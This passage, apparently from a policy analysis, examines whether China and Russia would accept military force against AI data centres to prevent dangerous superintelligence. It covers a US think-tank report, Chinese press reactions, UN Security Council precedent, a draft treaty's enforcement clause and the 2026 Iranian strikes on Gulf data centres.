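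Neither the recommendations nor the executive summary mentions military strikes, but press accounts quote passages that do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the statement that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes's warning that a strike would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. At an online event on 3 September 2026, Stokes said that US agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Stokes therefore wanted the US government to consider strikes and prepare for the decision, but did not call for carrying them out. In May, Stokes and Remler (2026) had urged the United States to talk to China about military AI.

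Only the draft treaty bases its case mainly on a danger to everyone. Stokes discusses loss of control, but the intervention in the report is meant to stop China from getting AGI while the United States pursues it too. Beijing could easily portray that as rivalry.

### Chinese reactions to the talk of strikes

Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, wrote the most belligerent reply. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should attack US bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific while striking targets in the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he was writing as a private citizen and noted that officials do not discuss such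 scenarios in public.

Other commentators were milder. The news site Guancha (观察者网), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), said that competition in technology was no reason to declare war. It quoted an American critic of Stokes, the arms analyst William Hartung, who called the idea extremely reckless, and it summarised China's AI policy in its own words. In 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in Shanghai, attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

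None of this was government policy. A second article, *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (Hu, 2026), does quote Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who said China's AI was the result of scientific self-reliance and told Washington to stop making false accusations. But Mao was answering a US charge that six Chinese companies had copied American models, and was not talking about strikes.

Hu also collected American remarks that would make Beijing doubt an appeal to humanity. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China got ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described private Chinese companies in AI and other advanced fields as legitimate targets for espionage. A Chinese official who read both remarks would probably suspect that any attack was meant to win the race and any inspection to steal technology.

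### What the two governments say about AI

China's official position combines concern about losing control of AI with an insistence on sovereignty. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that AI must always remain under human control and that all countries have equal rights to develop and use it. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. The next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and it wants the UN to be the main forum for setting rules.

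These commitments would fit a treaty much better than a strike. Beijing accepts that AI could escape human control, but the remedies it promotes are standards, testing, and help for poorer countries. It could also cite its language about equal rights against any state that trains large models itself but bombs others for doing so.

Russia is more concerned about dependence on foreign technology. In November 2023 Putin said that a foreign monopoly on AI in Russia would be unacceptable and dangerous. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should be discussing the subject at all, while China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against letting AI run out of control. Putin came closer to Zhang's view in February 2024, when he told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that countries would need an international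 agreement on AI once they recognised the threat, as they had with nuclear weapons. He did not suggest using force to uphold such an agreement.

Washington is also an obstacle to a mandate for force, which would need the United States to vote in favour or at least abstain. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

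The United States and China have nevertheless begun to discuss the risks. Their officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), from Taiwan's 愛傳媒, cited Reuters in reporting plans for a first formal dialogue on AI safety in mid-September, covering dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Such talks could lead the two sides to describe the danger in the same way, but that would not commit either to accept force, as the long agreement over North Korea's weapons shows.

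### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran has already attacked data centres, though in retaliation for a war rather than to stop a dangerous AI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A strike soon afterwards damaged a third in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called these the first deliberate military attacks on private-sector data centres.

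China and Russia abstained on Resolution 2817, and China later criticised Iran, but both responses concerned Iran's whole campaign against the Gulf states, so they are little evidence of whether either government considers servers a legitimate target. The strikes are relevant to the cases below mainly because the buildings stood in Gulf states and belonged to an American company.

### A strike without authorisation

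Suppose the United States bombed data centres abroad without asking the Security Council, and said that an AI in training there could kill everyone. Several of the complaints about Libya concerned how NATO had used its mandate, and those would not apply to a strike that had no mandate. China and Russia could still raise their objection over Iraq and Iran, that no state may appoint itself the judge of another. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, complained in June 2025 about acting on "possible future threats", and that complaint would also apply.

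The attackers would have trouble finding a legal basis. A laboratory that risks losing control of its AI is not carrying out the armed attack that Article 51 requires. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action, but this stretches self-defence to cover an accident that has not happened.

The legal doctrine of necessity fits the claim better. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, accepted that a state may sometimes breach an obligation if that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. One of its examples is the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off England in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck outside its territorial waters to limit the oil spill, and no government protested. But the Commission said necessity cannot excuse breaches of the most basic rules of international law, which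 include the ban on aggression. The Torrey Canyon was also an abandoned ship, whereas a strike on a national AI programme would hit a site on another state's territory.

If the data centres were in China or Russia, the legal debate would hardly matter. Either government would treat the strike as an attack on its country and would have to decide whether to retaliate, with nuclear weapons available if it did. This is an inference, though the safest in this section.

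If the AI programme were in a third country, China and Russia would most likely respond as they did when Iran was attacked. They would condemn the strike, call an emergency meeting, propose a resolution that the United States could veto, and stay out of the fighting. If investigators later showed that the AI had been close to escaping control, both governments might privately accept the result while still calling the attack illegal. They did something similar in 2003, when they opposed the invasion of Iraq and then voted to recognise the occupying powers. Covert sabotage would put them under less pressure to respond, since a government can ignore an attack that nobody has admitted.

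### A Council mandate against a state with no veto

The Council could lawfully authorise the same attack if it found that the AI programme threatened international peace. R2P would not justify the attack, because building a dangerous machine is not one of the four crimes it covers. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to develop ASI. China has repeatedly opposed widening R2P and does not belong to the International Criminal Court, so it would probably resist this change too.

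The veto is the larger obstacle. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto the use of force on its own territory. The United States and China lead the world in AI and are the two states most likely to build ASI, and each can veto force against itself. The General Assembly could recommend action, but China and Russia maintain that only the Council can authorise force.

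Permanent members can also use their vetoes to shelter states that do not have one. If a dangerous model were running on American-owned servers in the Emirates, such as Amazon's, Washington could veto a resolution authorising an attack on them. China could do the same for a partner that hosted Chinese companies. A mandate is realistic only against a state that has no protector among the five permanent members and whose programme alarms all of them.

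Even then, China and Russia would probably start with sanctions, as they did with North Korea. For an AI programme, the equivalent might be a ban on chip sales and a demand for inspections. Those measures could work, since advanced AI needs many specialised chips, but they could also take too long. Bahrain's draft on the Strait of Hormuz went through 17 days of revisions before China and Russia vetoed it, and an AI project might make a great deal of progress during several rounds of negotiation.

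China and Russia could become more willing to accept a strike in two cases, though both are inferences. The danger might threaten them directly, which the violence in Libya never did. Or the host government might lose control of its own AI and ask for help. Since 2011 both states have tended to vote for protective force when the local government agreed to it, and a government afraid of its own AI might agree quickly. Such an operation would resemble the mission in Mali more than the war in Libya.

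If the government refused, Beijing and Moscow would be more likely to abstain than to vote yes. They would probably demand a list of facilities, an expiry date, regular reports and a ban on changing the government. These terms would address their complaints about Resolution 1973, but both countries have abstained before on mandates with time limits and reporting rules, so good drafting alone would not be enough to win their votes.

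### Force that the target accepted in advance

A government can also consent to force in advance. The African Union's members did this in its founding treaty of 2000, which lets the organisation intervene in any of them over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity if their heads of state decide to. A more one-sided treaty, signed in 1921, let Soviet troops enter Persia if a third power used the country as a base against Russia. The Soviet Union cited that clause when it invaded Iran in 1941, and Iran repudiated it in 1979.

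The draft ASI treaty would rest on this kind of consent, at least for states that joined. The table compares Article XII against the six complaints China and Russia made about Libya.

| Complaint about Libya | What Article XII offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Force came before diplomacy had failed | Force is a last resort, after steps such as sanctions | Attackers may skip those steps in an emergency |
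| The mandate was vague | Force may only prevent the development or deployment of ASI | Each member judges for itself whether the evidence is credible |
| Outsiders took sides | The target is a technology | A strike on one AI power helps its rivals |
| Outsiders removed a government | Attackers may not use ASI as a pretext for regime change | No outside body can halt an attacker that goes too far |
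| Nobody had to account for the bombing | Attackers publish a statement, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action | The review comes after the bombs |
| The country fell into chaos | Permanent occupation is forbidden | There is no duty to repair the damage |

On regime change, this clearly improves on Resolution 1973, which did not mention it. The weak point is that the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would need consensus to inspect a suspected site, but a strike would not require the council's consensus. Any member with credible evidence could attack, and the others would have promised not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's conditions. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not another member's strike on it.

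Beijing would almost certainly ask for a vote before any strike. That change would completely protect both China and the United States, leaving the treaty with the same gap as the Security Council. If the clause stayed as it is, China would have to trust an American judgement about a danger inside China. Russia would object that the draft gives it no seat on the Executive Council, although the council can expand. Since Russia has objected most strongly when Western governments make the decisions, it would probably refuse to join without a seat. These predictions are not based on anything either government has said about the draft.

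Consent also has legal limits. A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other agreements. The draft's only justification for force against non-members would therefore be its self-defence argument. A member may leave on 12 months' notice after giving up its large chip clusters, but it remains exposed to Protective Actions if it later works on ASI. Supporters could say it agreed to this when it joined, but the state would say, as Iran did in 1979, that it had withdrawn its consent.

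The precedents cited in the paper would not persuade China or Russia. They include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, both of which China and Russia condemned. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the paper also draws on, is a better guide to what the two might accept. Both countries belong to it. It allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites and sends grave cases to the UN. An AI treaty on that model would return enforcement to the Security Council, where China and Russia could block it.

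### A strike by China or Russia

A rule that allows states to stop whoever gets closest to ASI would expose the United States first. According to Guancha's summary, Stokes's report cites an estimate that American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that any state's bid for dominance invites sabotage by its rivals. China therefore has some reason to want the leader restrained. Russia is further behind in AI and has less to lose if attacks on data centres become normal.

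To justify a strike, Russia would probably speak of protection in public and rely on self-defence in its formal letters, as it did over Georgia and Ukraine. China would be more likely to call its action a counterattack. If the target were on Taiwan, China would call the strike an internal matter. Taiwan matters for AI because TSMC, a company based there, makes most of the advanced logic chips that serve as the main processors in AI hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate its share of the most advanced ones at around 90 per cent.

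If China or Russia carried out such a strike, other governments would immediately quote back what Fu and Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said about the strikes on Iran. Russia has tolerated that kind of inconsistency since 2008. China would lose more, because its more consistent record on outside force is part of its appeal to developing countries. Either could veto a Security Council resolution against it. If the target were American, the risk of nuclear war would be a greater restraint, making a cyberattack or covert sabotage more plausible than bombing.

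None of this would mean that China or Russia had accepted a general right to protect humanity by force. A state may claim an exception for itself and deny it to other states, as Russia has done with its neighbours.

### The best case for a yes

In Libya and Syria, the people in danger lived far from Beijing and Moscow. An AI that could kill everyone would threaten Chinese and Russian citizens and leaders as much as anyone else. Both governments have suspected that Western appeals to protection conceal Western interests, but they would have their own interest in stopping a programme that endangered them.

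China and Russia have also joined the United States in restricting other countries' weapons while keeping their own. The Soviet Union and the United States drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and China joined it in 1992. All three later voted for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. An agreement to prevent smaller states from building ASI would continue that practice, particularly if the three had also agreed to stop building it themselves.

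The terms could then meet most of the complaints about Libya. Chinese, Russian and American experts would verify the evidence together. The Security Council would name the buildings and chip clusters to be disabled, leave the government in place, and end the operation once inspectors confirmed that the work had stopped. Chinese or Russian forces might take part, so that neither country had to rely on NATO's interpretation of the mandate. If the danger were clear and the target had no powerful allies, China or Russia would find a veto hard to explain at home.

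### The best case for a no

Evidence that an AI programme threatens humanity would be much harder to agree on than evidence about a nuclear bomb. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous AI. The Council would be acting on a forecast that experts dispute. China and Russia remember that the United States presented wrong intelligence about Iraq with great confidence, even though it concerned weapons whose effects everyone understood.

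The target would also be harder to isolate. Data centres can serve hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as researchers, so an attack could hurt civilians and weaken the state. The attack might not remove the danger, since the developers could have copied the model elsewhere and would still know how to build another. If the attacker kept its own programme, the strike would leave it further ahead. Beijing could reasonably ask why the danger to humanity justified destroying one country's chips and not the other's.

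The precedent of North Korea also counts against a yes, although a threat of extinction might change both governments' calculations entirely.

On the present record, China and Russia would probably both reject such a strike. Accepting one would depend on their seeing the same evidence as the United States and sharing control of the response. Governments that trusted each other that much would usually have other ways to stop a small state's programme, starting with restricting its supply of chips, and would need force only if those failed or time ran out. A great power that trusted the others enough to accept a strike on its own territory would probably also trust them enough to agree to shut the programme down.

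### What would show that either had changed its mind

Warnings about loss of control would not be enough, since China already issues them while defending every country's right to develop AI. Nor would articles by commentators or attendance at talks. The following would be real evidence, with the strongest first:

- Ratifying a treaty that allowed others to use force on its own territory, without a veto over the decision and without a reservation to the clause.
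- Voting yes on a Council resolution that authorised force against an AI programme over the objections of a functioning government.
- An official statement, from the leader or the foreign ministry, that a danger from AI could justify force without the host state's consent. A statement that named the Council as the only body able to authorise it would be a smaller change than one that did not.
- Voting for binding sanctions on a country because of its AI programme. This would show that the government regarded AI as a threat to peace, but both states have imposed sanctions many times without going on to accept force.

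An abstention would be harder to interpret because, as with Libya, it would allow the strike to go ahead without necessarily meaning approval. The two governments' explanations of the vote would matter more than the abstention. If Beijing or Moscow called the case exceptional and said it set no precedent, as China did when the Council created the combat brigade in Congo, it would be accepting one operation while keeping its general objection. Silence after an unauthorised strike would be even weaker evidence of acceptance, because a government may stay quiet to protect its relations with the attacker.
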